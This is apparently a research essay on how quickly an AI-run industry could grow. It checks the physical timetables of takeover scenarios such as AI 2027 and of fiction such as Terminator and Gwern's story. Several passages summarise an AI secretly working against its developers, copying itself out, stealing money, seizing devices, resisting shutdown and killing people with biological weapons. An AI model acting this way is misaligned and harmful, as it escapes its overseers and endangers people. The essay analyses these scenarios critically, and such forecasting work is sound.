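If factories took a year to start working, the economy would double in about four months, no matter how quickly its panels produced the energy used to make them. That is still much faster than the one-year estimate for today's methods.

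### Why robots and chips may be the tighter limit

Binder's calculation covers only energy. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing.

Computing had the shortest payback time in the table of industries, so the cost of chip factories is unlikely to be the problem. But payback times don't include the three to five years it takes to build a chip factory, which cheap energy would not shorten.

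Marinko (2026) similarly argues in *What the Comments Taught Me* that industrial processes limit self-replicating space probes more than physics does. A machine may have enough energy and materials to copy itself, but the many steps from rock to finished parts may still take too long or fail too often.

Some raw materials would also run short. Expanding Binder's system to 100 terawatts (the world uses about 18) would take about 310,000 tonnes of caesium, but known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes. It would also take more iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater could supply more iodine, and engineers could probably design perovskite cells without caesium, but the redesign would take time.

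Land is a firmer limit, because at about 6,000 terawatts the panels would cover all the land on Earth. Reaching that level from current power use would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Growth this fast could transform the world, but it couldn't last long on one planet.

### Living things as a benchmark

Another way to estimate the maximum speed is to look at how quickly living things reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar focus on animals with brains because bacteria may be too simple to build a complex economy. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. Rats can double in about six weeks. They conclude that a robot population might eventually double in days or weeks.

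A fly has a large advantage over a factory because other organisms have already made its food. A forum commenter called lorentz manifold compares this to a robot that finds ready-made parts lying everywhere. The commenter estimates that organisms can turn such food into new tissue for about 1 MJ per kilogram, while industry needs about 100 MJ per kilogram to make machinery from rock.

The same commenter puts the power of industrial machinery at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. If making a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ, machinery would need between four months and three years to process enough energy to copy its own mass. If it takes 1 MJ, that falls to between one and twelve days. Most of the difference in how fast factories and flies can reproduce could therefore come from the flies' food.

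Machines that consumed plants and animals might gain the same advantage until none were left. After that, they would have to extract materials from air, water and rock.

Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes its own food. It doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days using sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts, so ready-made food can't be the whole explanation for fast growth. But duckweed doesn't have to smelt ore or make anything except more duckweed. Binder similarly points out that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

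Davidson and Hadshar also argue that small machines would copy themselves faster, because they have more surface for absorbing materials relative to their mass. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them only proposals. Their trendline is:

*t* = 1.78 × 10^7 × *M*^(1/4)

With *M* in kilograms and *t* in seconds, the formula gives a replication time of about a week for a replicator weighing a milligram and seven months for one weighing a kilogram. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that a tiny factory that assembles small parts into larger ones would take 10 times as long to copy itself if it were 1,000 times heavier, compared with 5.6 times as long for living things.

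The trendline is a poor guide to ordinary industry. It implies that a 1,000-tonne replicator would take almost 18 years to double, whereas Binder calculates that a whole economy of much larger factories could double in about one year. Small size also helps less once there are many machines. lorentz manifold points out that tiny machines that pile up block one another's supplies and trap heat, so they start to behave like one large object.

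In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI accepts fruit flies as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but regards them as weak evidence about AI. They are even weaker evidence about when machines could double that fast. Evolution took billions of years to produce organisms that multiply at this rate, and their existence doesn't show how long engineers would need to design a machine that could do the same while making steel and chips.

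### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar use this pattern to estimate how quickly robot growth might accelerate. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same resources can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

For the American economy as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar assume that production must double three times for each halving of cost. Estimates range from 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries and from 2 to 10 for energy industries. Computer chips are an exception, at only 0.2. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling but doesn't publish its data, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely.

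They estimate the eventual limit by assuming that humanoid robots would use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, at 100 watts each. That would power 10^14 robots, a billion times as many as people have ever made. The doubling time starts at one year and falls to a few days in their slow case, a few hours in their middle case, and less than a second in their fast case.

A doubling time of less than a second is absurd for a physical machine, and the other results are also too low. Robots can become a billion times more numerous because there are so few of them now, but the steel mills, mines and power stations that supply them are already enormous. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10,000 terawatts, only 550 times current power use, so the rest of industry has far less room to grow and improve through experience. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they leave out this equipment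 and that it could slow growth.

The same calculation for industry as a whole gives more modest results. If costs halve every *n* doublings of production, and the initial doubling time is one year, the doubling time after *t* years is 1 − 0.69*t*/*n* years.

| Doublings of production per halving of cost (*n*) | Doubling time after 3 years | Total growth in 3 years | Doubling time after 550-fold growth |
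|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit reached after 1.4 years | 550-fold | 16 hours |
| 3 | 4 months | 35-fold | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 7 months | 15-fold | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 10-fold | 6 months |

Without any learning, industry would grow eightfold in three years. With learning at the economy-wide rate, it would grow 35-fold, though doubling times would still be well above a few days.

These figures may still be too optimistic for basic materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, so their energy use can halve at most once more. Learning could continue through designs that use less material, as Binder's solar film does, but a robot arm can't be made that thin because it has to be strong enough to lift things.

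AI could learn more than human engineers do from each robot built. That would probably cause a one-time drop in cost rather than make costs fall faster with each doubling of production. If AI learned ten times as much from every unit, doubling production would still only double its total experience.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The shortest doubling times in takeover scenarios usually depend on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology that would use machines to build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Eric Drexler developed the idea in a 1991 thesis, which describes factories with molecule-sized belts, gears and arms.

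The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity and simple molecules, such as natural gas, to build products out of diamond-like material. One nanofactory could build another, so the first would quickly lead to many.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky often uses this technology to illustrate how a superintelligence could gain power quickly. In his account, the superintelligence works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which send back proteins. When someone mixes the proteins, they form a simple molecular builder. That builder makes a better one, and after another stage or two the superintelligence has machines made of diamond-like material, which Yudkowsky has called "diamondoid bacteria".

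The building stage could be short. A machine with the mass of a bacterium, about 10^−15 kilograms, would need 80 doublings to become a million tonnes of machines. At one doubling a day, that takes less than three months, if the machines can get enough energy and materials and get rid of their heat. Almost all the uncertainty is about how long it would take to invent the first such machine.

titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) examines how far researchers have got. The author, a physicist who simulates matter at this scale, follows the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to show that a tool could place atoms on diamond, then to assemble complex structures, and then to run many tools at once. They expected to finish these steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

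Their published work was almost entirely theoretical. In one simulation, a tool pressed two carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and pulled away. The atoms bonded to the surface easily, but they tended to come off with the tool. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip worked reliably, but titotal doubts this result. The original simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

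Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the right kind of diamond surface, so experimenters had no practical way to check whether the atoms were in the right place. The team switched to silicon and used a tool tip to operate an atomic-scale mechanical switch.

Other laboratories have achieved more with different methods. IBM arranged xenon atoms into its initials in 1990, and another team used mechanical force to move selected silicon atoms in 2003. British researchers made a molecular arm that uses changes in acidity to pick up another molecule and put it down elsewhere. One team used robots made of DNA to target tumours in mice. None of these systems comes close to building a copy of itself.

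At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away, if it is possible at all. Readers objected that the essay mostly assumes there will be no intelligence explosion, while Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the 60-year figure, but titotal is right that the physical difficulties still matter, since a superintelligence would have to solve them too.

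The essay briefly considers very advanced AI, arguing that accurate chemistry simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and that people have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. One reader replied that a patient AI could easily wait weeks or months for a simulation. Robotic laboratories could replace the people, but the AI would have to build them without nanotechnology.

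Another objection is that diamond was only an example, and that an AI could kill people with engineered bacteria instead. That may be true, but such bacteria would not end the AI's dependence on people. Other readers argued that when someone's favourite example turns out to be very difficult, confidence in the general claim should fall at least a little.

Self-replicating machines would face further problems outside a laboratory. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another critique, points out that very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than the next, so they couldn't use methods that melt materials. Machines made of rare elements would also struggle to find more of them. Even algae and bacteria often stop growing when they run out of iron.

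Nanotechnology would also face limits on energy. Binder calculates that its energy supply would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it used all its energy where that energy was collected.

### How long invention would take

Cotra has written that "a year or two into this process" of AI building better AI, the result would probably include molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI quotes her to show that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but rarely how difficult a particular technology would be to develop. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research could make AI far better than human experts, but questions whether a shortage of expert workers is the main obstacle to these technologies.

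Its remedy is a procedure that some researchers could follow for each important technology:

1. Define the technology precisely, for example a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onwards.
2. State what the AI can do, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

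Binder's solar design is the only public example Epoch AI knows of. Binder defines the technology in great detail and assumes abundant robot labour. Binder then estimates how fast the system could double after "decades of engineering advances", but doesn't calculate how long AI would take to make those advances.

Epoch AI gives two examples to show that engineering calculations can predict new technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and used it to show that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, while those burning gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites above the equator could relay signals around most of the world, about 19 years before satellites did so.

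Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases because they succeeded, and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse. Both men were right about what was possible, but they couldn't have worked out the date from their calculations, which didn't cover the years of work on engines, materials and guidance that came next.

Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to model than a superintelligence, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. This responds to some people's objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If the expert-level systems could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems could too. If they failed, smarter ones might still succeed, but forecasters would then know which extra ability they were disagreeing about.

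A simple calculation shows what such an estimate would have to settle for nanotechnology. Suppose it would take people 60 years, as titotal guesses, and that AI reduces the time spent on thinking and design to almost nothing. The remaining time depends on how much of the work consists of physical steps that AI can't speed up:

| Share of the 60 years that AI can't shorten | Time to invent |
|---|---|
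| One-third | 20 years |
| 10% | 6 years |
| 5% | 3 years |
| 2% | 14 months |

AI would have to cut the time by about 97% or more to reach Cotra's year or two. Running many experiments at once would help if they didn't depend on each other's results. Nobody has measured these shares for nanotechnology, so forecasts of two years and of twenty are both mostly guesses.

Binder's solar power system would probably take less time to invent, because laboratories have already made versions of its most important parts. Engineers would still have to develop and test film that survives outdoors. Once the first gigawatt was running, ten doublings of 16 days each would raise capacity to about 1,000 gigawatts in just over five months. An AI system that began in January 2028 and needed that much power by the end of 2030 could therefore spend about two and a half years inventing the system and building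 the first gigawatt.

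## How published forecasts set their physical timetables

A takeover scenario needs two sets of dates, one for the AI and one for the factories and robots it will use. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives both. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system that secretly works against it, and AI takes over the world. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to safer systems and people stay in control.

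AI 2027, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, though its authors' median estimates were somewhat later.

### From superintelligence to takeover in two and a half years

The race ending has this timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every mental task |
| During 2028 | The United States and China create special economic zones for AI-run factories |
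| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded, and people realise they are obsolete |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

In the zones, governments waive the usual rules and an AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and high wages attract people who have lost their jobs. These workers do much of the early construction, while the AI watches through phones and augmented-reality glasses and tells them how to build each part of the factory. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity is used to expand production further.

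The slowdown ending has a more detailed and faster plan. American car plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this in February 2028, two months before it has a superintelligence. The projection at that point is a million robots a month by mid-2028, six months earlier than in the race ending. This total includes humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment.

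### How fast robot production would have to grow

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, which is 750 times as many, or 9.6 doublings. Production would have to double every 3.8 months to grow that much between mid-2025 and mid-2028. The race ending allows six more months, so production would have to double every 4.4 months.

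Humanoid production has doubled about every six months since 2022, though slightly more slowly in 2026. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint Research expects, reaching 12 million a year would take a 240-fold increase. Production would have to double every three months to get there by mid-2028, or every 3.8 months by the end of 2028.

These rates assume that every robot is a humanoid. A broader count makes the forecast much easier to meet:

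| What counts as a robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time to reach 12 million a year by mid-2028 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 3.8 months | 4.4 months |
| Humanoids, quadrupeds and robotic arms | 667,000 | 8.6 months | 10 months |
| All of these, plus drones and wheeled robots | About 50 million | Already reached | Already reached |

Replacing human workers takes machines that can do their jobs, so robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars would not be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect many of the new machines to stay in one place, like today's machine tools. The relevant doubling time is therefore probably between those in the first two rows.

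If all 12 million robots were humanoids of today's design, they would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times current world production. Denain and Rivière thought that increase was plausible by 2030 if demand surged, and put the limit on humanoid production at a little over 15 million a year by the end of 2030. The race ending comes close to that limit two years earlier. However, Denain and Rivière assumed human managers, while the AI in the scenario designs better robots that are cheaper to make and might need fewer scarce parts.

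### A fivefold speed-up of wartime conversion

The robot forecast is based on the conversion of car factories during the Second World War. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast. They call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain about it.

The wartime growth rates that Denain and Rivière collected, such as 4.47x a year for American tanks and 2.8x for fighters, show how much depends on the factor of five. Suppose humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, as they assume. It then has to grow 60-fold to reach a million a month:

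| Speed of growth | Date of a million a month, at the tank rate | At the fighter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in wartime | September 2030 | December 2031 |
| Twice as fast | May 2029 | December 2029 |
| Five times as fast | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The fivefold speed-up is enough for the robots to arrive by the date given in the race ending, so the forecast is at least consistent with its own assumptions. Without it, the robots would arrive after the point in that ending when the AI kills everyone.

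The evidence for the speed-up is thin. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take the claim "with a massive grain of salt" and add that they would otherwise forecast much faster growth. The data centre, Colossus, used a building and turbines that already existed, so it is better evidence for fast assembly than for fast production of parts.

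Converting the car plants may be easier than supplying them with motors and reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that conversion takes 6 to 10 months even without advanced AI, so plants bought in February 2028 could be ready by the end of the year. A fivefold speed-up would reduce this to between five and nine weeks, and the supply of motors and reducers would have to grow just as quickly.

### Growth after the first million a month

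Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones could double their economy in about a year with no outside help. Growth would be faster at first, because the zones could buy parts and materials from the rest of the world and take over its old equipment. This advantage would shrink as the robot economy outgrew its suppliers.

The estimate of a year relies partly on comparing a factory's weight with the weight of its output. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space, and would weigh about 590,000 tons if it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building. It makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. At that rate, it would produce its own weight in cars in under five months.

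That comparison leaves out the steel mills, battery factories and power stations that supply the plant. Binder's input-output calculation includes them and gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if people consume nothing, so an estimate of one year is slightly optimistic but not unreasonable.

The events of 2029 and 2030 require much faster growth. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, from a doubling time of around 20 years. The new doubling time would be 20 / 10^1.5 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. At this rate, output would grow about fivefold between the end of 2028 and mid-2030.

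A fivefold increase would not be enough to fill large parts of the ocean or cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. On Binder's figures, panels covering an area equal to only a tenth of the world's land would supply about 600 terawatts, 33 times the world's current power use. If the robot economy's power use at the end of 2028 equalled the world's current use, it would have to double every 3.6 months to reach 600 terawatts by mid-2030. If it started at 1% of the world's current use, it would have to double about every seven weeks.

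Kokotajlo and colleagues defend such rates with examples from biology. They note that insect and plant populations can double in weeks, and imagine artificial algae that double twice a day and cover the oceans in two months. Their timetable therefore starts with converted car factories and ends with technology that nobody has invented. Car factories can't support the rates required later in the timetable, and the forecast gives the AI only about two years to invent something that can.

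The AI might be able to do without people sooner than it could cover the planet. If robot production grew steadily from 200,000 to 12 million a year during 2028 and then doubled every 7.6 months, the zones would have made about 25 million robots by the end of 2029. Binder assumes a robot working around the clock does the work of about four people, so these robots would replace roughly 100 million workers. That would be far too few to make everyone else's work obsolete, but it could be enough to maintain the AI industry, since Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

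### How the forecast has held up

The group behind the scenario compared it with later events and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. Its later estimates range from 70% to 90%.

The scenario's measurable predictions about hardware cover computing power, electricity and spending on data centres. Others cover benchmark scores, company revenue and how much AI speeds up research. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was slightly larger than Dean had forecast, and spending has run about a year ahead of his forecast. Slower progress was therefore probably due more to what AI could do than to a shortage of chips.

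Electricity forecasts are harder to judge. *AI 2027* puts AI's peak worldwide power demand at 38 gigawatts in 2026, well above the 29 gigawatts in Dean's supplement. The IEA's satellite count covers too few sites to show which figure is more accurate.

Some of the scenario's software predictions were clearly correct. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, credits it with predicting that coding agents would rise and quickly take over in early 2026.

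In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication, in December 2027. At 65% of the forecast pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. If the robot factories still took another year, production at these paces would first reach a million robots a month between spring 2029 and spring 2030.

The robot buildup might take longer than a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, have already built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, which gives the AI a head start in manufacturing and plenty of data on physical work. Progress appears to be behind that prediction. Tesla disclosed no production figure for its humanoid in July 2026, and most humanoids still do little useful work. The robot timetable depends more on these existing fleets and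 factories than on the number of chips.

### A robot industry that comes first

Dean published a slower scenario of his own, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), seven months after *AI 2027*. He posted it on the forum LessWrong under his first name. In the story, AI fully automates coding at AI companies in January 2033, and superintelligence follows that summer in one branch and in 2035 in the other. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it is not very well researched.

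In this scenario, people build most of the robots before superhuman AI exists. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, at around $20,000 each. By early 2032, it makes 100 million robots a year at around $2,000 each, so production doubles about every 11 months for almost eight years. The United States has spent as much as China, but its robots cost five times more per unit, so it has 40 million in use while China has 200 million.

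The fall in price is plausible if production grows that fast. The number of robots in China rises 100-fold while the price falls tenfold, so the price halves with every two doublings in number. Davidson and Hadshar thought each halving would likely take one to five doublings. The growth is harder to believe, since annual installations of industrial robots are on course to double only about every nine years. It also requires new kinds of robot that can handle objects in homes and on building sites, which the story has working reliably by about 2030.

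romeo also includes delays that *AI 2027* mostly leaves out. Makers of gas turbines plan two to three years ahead and keep underestimating demand from AI. American solar developers depend on Chinese materials, and in 2028 American AI companies add more computing capacity abroad than at home. Between 2031 and early 2034, chip production grows 1.6x a year in the West, close to the 1.7x that Dean's earlier figures implied for the years after 2027.

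In the story, China's chip production doubles every year over the same period, thanks to robots and to Chinese-made EUV machines, which enter mass production in 2031. ASML, which makes all EUV machines today, used about 300,000 employee-years of research between 2000 and 2024, or 12,000 a year. The two Chinese projects employ about 20,000 people between them, 1.7 times ASML's average. That staffing roughly supports romeo's assumption that China initially moves twice as fast as ASML did, especially with help from former ASML employees and stolen designs, but it doesn't explain why the pace later rises to four times ASML's. After talking to experts, romeo came to think that China would probably take longer than the story says.

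### Growth under an agreement

*AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the earlier scenario, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise arrive in 2030.

Industry keeps growing despite the delay. A reader of the group's announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments severely limit AI progress and robot production. Output would have to double every 1.3 years, which means growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. In Binder's model, the factor is 1.8 if people consume nothing and 1.4 if they consume a normal share of output. The plan's growth rate is therefore high for a world in which people also become 200 times richer, unless technology improves a great deal.

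Other forecasts include futures in which none of this happens soon. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers five scenarios. In the slowest, "Slow Burn", AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks in 2030, and limited adoption adds little to the economy. CFG's *The future of AI* covers futures from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

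| Scenario | Date of superhuman AI | Time from then to an automated industry | Main stated bottleneck | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | About two years | Buying and assembling equipment | Wartime conversion, sped up fivefold |
| romeo, faster branch | Summer 2033 | Under a year, because the robots already exist | Chip-making machines and American electricity | The author's guesses about robot prices and spending |
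| AI Futures Project, Plan A | 2040, or 2030 without an agreement | Automation mostly comes first | Agreed limits on AI and robots | The group's economic model |
| UK Government, Slow Burn | Not by 2030 | No automated industry by 2030 | Slow AI progress and limited adoption | An assumed slowdown |

The first three scenarios differ by more than 12 years on when superintelligence arrives but much less on how fast industry can grow. Their doubling times are roughly 8 months to a year for the robot economy, 11 months for Chinese robot production and 16 months for world output. So most of the disagreement about when a takeover could happen is about AI. But the similar growth rates only weakly confirm one another, because all three scenarios come from the same small group of people.

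### Whether the factories come too easily

Critics argue that fast scenarios leave out the difficulty of building factories and getting permits. Robots would have to build and run mines, power stations and chip plants reliably, and even ordinary factory jobs such as folding sheet metal are hard to automate. Permits, raw materials and transport could each add years. A recession or a fall in AI investment could also stop construction before the robots were good enough to continue it.

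Kokotajlo and colleagues answer the point about permits with the special economic zones, where both governments waive the rules because they fear losing an arms race. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can buy the factories it needs with less than 1% of its shares (0.5% would be worth $50 billion). The factories' owners also expect large profits and are eager to cooperate.

Governments might not be so helpful. In the slowdown ending itself, most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20% a month after the zones begin. Even Texas paused new data-centre connections in 2026. Fear of China could outweigh public opinion, but the scenario depends on both countries' governments staying helpful for several years.

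A reader responding to AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related objection to the newer plan, arguing that it assumes political leaders will see AI as a race with China to superintelligence and ignores the chance that the American government will take over the AI companies. A government takeover could speed up construction or stop it, depending on what officials wanted.

Defenders of fast timelines respond to the objection about factories by arguing that superhuman planners would waste very little time. In the slowdown ending, AI systems phone every supplier, track each shipment, and notice when a worker is about to install the wrong part. Defenders also argue that AI capable of automating its own research would probably soon be able to control robots well. Critics such as Lee, who think robots' bodies are also inadequate, would not accept this second argument.

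Better planning would shorten delays caused by mistakes, missing parts and idle workers. It would do less to shorten the queues for gas turbines and EUV machines, which exist because customers order more than manufacturers can make. With government backing, the zones could take equipment that other buyers had ordered. That could work for the first million robots a month, when the zones are a small part of the world economy. As the zones grew, there would be fewer other buyers to take equipment from, and they would have to wait for new turbine factories and chip-making machines.

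## How fiction and popular accounts shorten the build-up

Unlike forecasters who give a date for an AI takeover, novelists and film-makers don't have to explain who built the factories or how long the work took. Most stories shorten the build-up in one of five ways: the AI takes control of existing machines, the plot skips the years of construction, the AI invents something without having to develop it, the AI seizes computing power instead of waiting for new chips, or people do the physical work.

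### Taking over existing machines

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government builds a supercomputer called Colossus inside the Rocky Mountains, powers it with its own nuclear reactor, and puts it in charge of the country's nuclear missiles. As soon as Colossus is switched on, it reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine. The two computers connect and start to cooperate. When both governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments quickly restore the link.

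In the film, people finish the chips, the power station and the weapons before the plot begins, so the build-up causes no delay. The plot depends on this because Colossus has to be able to threaten people from the start. Colossus doesn't need robots, because frightened people carry out its orders.

Only the humans face a slow physical task. The two governments plan to secretly disarm the missiles by replacing their triggers with fakes, a job they expect to take three years. Colossus discovers the plan and punishes them.

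Colossus then designs a larger computer complex on the island of Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants would have to leave. Building it would probably take years, but Colossus already has control, so it can wait. Colossus would still depend on human workers, like the AI systems that Cotra imagines taking power before they can do without people.

An AI that seized today's machines would control many that can fly or weld but few that can repair a power station. Most industrial robots do a narrow set of tasks in a fixed place, and humanoid robots are still rare.

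### Skipping the years of construction

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet, an AI that controls American strategic defence, goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, which retaliates against the United States. Human fighters destroy Skynet's defence network in 2029.

Skynet has an army of robots in the future war of the first two *Terminator* films, but neither film shows how it built the factories that made them. *Terminator Salvation*, set in 2018, shows fortified factories that are already making robots.

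The missing 32 years are more than enough time to build an army. Suppose Skynet had 1,000 useful robots after the war, and their number grew steadily:

| Doubling time | Robots after 32 years |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 84,000 |
| 3 years | 1.6 million |
| 2 years | 66 million |

Even the fastest of these rates is slower than most estimates for an automated economy. The hard part is getting through the first few years, because a nuclear war would destroy many power stations and chip plants and kill the people who run them. If Skynet's chips lasted five to seven years, as today's AI chips do, it would need a working chip factory by about 2004. Building one takes three to five years even when suppliers are operating normally.

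In the first film, Skynet forces survivors to work, which is a partial answer. They could clear rubble and carry materials, but few would know how to make chips.

The plot needs the missiles to be ready in 1997, because Skynet is about to be switched off, but the robots aren't needed until much later. The writers could therefore have described a slow and difficult recovery without changing the ending.

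### Inventing without a development period

In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist's wife copies his mind into a quantum computer as he is dying. Over the next two years, he builds an underground research centre in a desert town and makes breakthroughs in medicine, energy, biology and nanotechnology. By the end, his microscopic machines are spreading around the world in water and on the wind.

Two years is a reasonable time to build a data centre, but it is far too short to develop the film's inventions unless AI can remove almost all of the usual delay. titotal guessed that nanotechnology alone would take at least 60 years, and the film also includes breakthroughs in three other fields. The AI expert Barney Pell also suspected that the film's self-organising particles would violate the laws of physics.

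The plot needs the particles, which heal people and let the scientist control them. It needs the short interval mainly because his wife, his best friend and the government's investigators all have to be there at the end. Electricity is a real constraint in the film, though. An artillery attack destroys much of the centre's power supply, leaving enough for only one of two urgent tasks.

Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, is a more extreme case. A company called ChipTec has found a way to send signals faster than light over distances of up to six miles. It uses the effect to connect 10 million processors into a thinking machine, Prime Intellect, which takes eleven months and four days to build.

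This part of the schedule is fairly careful. ChipTec has just opened a new chip plant, so it can devote its old one to the project. Production peaks at 40,000 tested processors a day. At that rate, making 10 million would take 250 days, which leaves almost three months for design changes and a slower start. The main shortcut is that engineers can turn a suggestion into a prototype chip overnight, which usually takes real chipmakers months.

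After that, the delays disappear. When the company threatens to shut the machine down, the machine asks to see the test data on faster-than-light signals. It then works out a new theory of physics in "less than a minute" and uses it to move a briefcase through space. Its only mistake is forgetting to hold up the briefcase, which falls back onto the table.

Williams avoids the need for a laboratory or factory by having the machine's own chips produce the effect. The machine tests the theory on a small region of space, corrects one physical constant, and moves on to the briefcase. The theory, experiments and finished technology all arrive within minutes.

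The plot needs the technology because much of the novel is about life after a machine has gained almost unlimited power. The machine's rapid development matters for one scene, in which the inventor considers cutting the electricity but can't bring himself to do it. If the machine had taken ten years to develop its powers, he and everyone else would have had many more chances to decide whether to turn it off.

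Even the eleven months reflect the computers of an earlier time. In notes on the novel, Williams compares each processor to a 4-megahertz chip of the early 1980s and places the machine's construction in about 1988. He recognised by 1994 that faster processors might make such a large project unnecessary. All 10 million processors have the same total clock speed as 40,000 running at 1 gigahertz, a number ChipTec's plant could make in a day.

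### Computing power from seized machines

For most of Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the AI builds almost nothing. The story's headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Week". An experimental AI at a large technology company comes to suspect that it is the kind of AI that seizes power in stories, and starts to behave like one. It copies itself to an outside computer, steals money to rent more chips, and then breaks into other people's devices.

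| Time in the story | Source of computing power | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| First day | A training run on 4,096 specialised chips | None |
| First weekend | Rented chips, at $50 million an hour | More than 100-fold |
| Sunday | About a billion seized devices | More than 10,000-fold |
| Tuesday | A secret supercomputer as well | Not stated |
| Thursday | A much larger version of the AI finishes training | Not applicable |

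The story first removes the wait for rented chips. Renting a high-end AI chip cost roughly $2,000 a month in the early 2020s, or $2.74 an hour. At that price, $50 million an hour would rent about 18 million chips, but chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The AI would have to find almost all of the world's AI chips idle on the same weekend. Prices might be lower in the story's unspecified future year, but other customers would still be using most of the chips.

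The seized devices are the larger shortcut. Manufacturers make over 100 million separate graphics processors a year by the story's estimate, so a billion is close to ten years' production. The AI would need nearly all of them to be working, switched on and connected to the internet.

If the AI did get them all, it would gain in an afternoon computing power that would normally take years to build up. In the story, each of the 4,096 specialised chips is worth at least eight ordinary devices. If such a chip were only as powerful as an H100, a billion devices would equal up to 125 million H100s, more than the 100 million H100 equivalents Dean forecasts for the whole world at the end of 2027.

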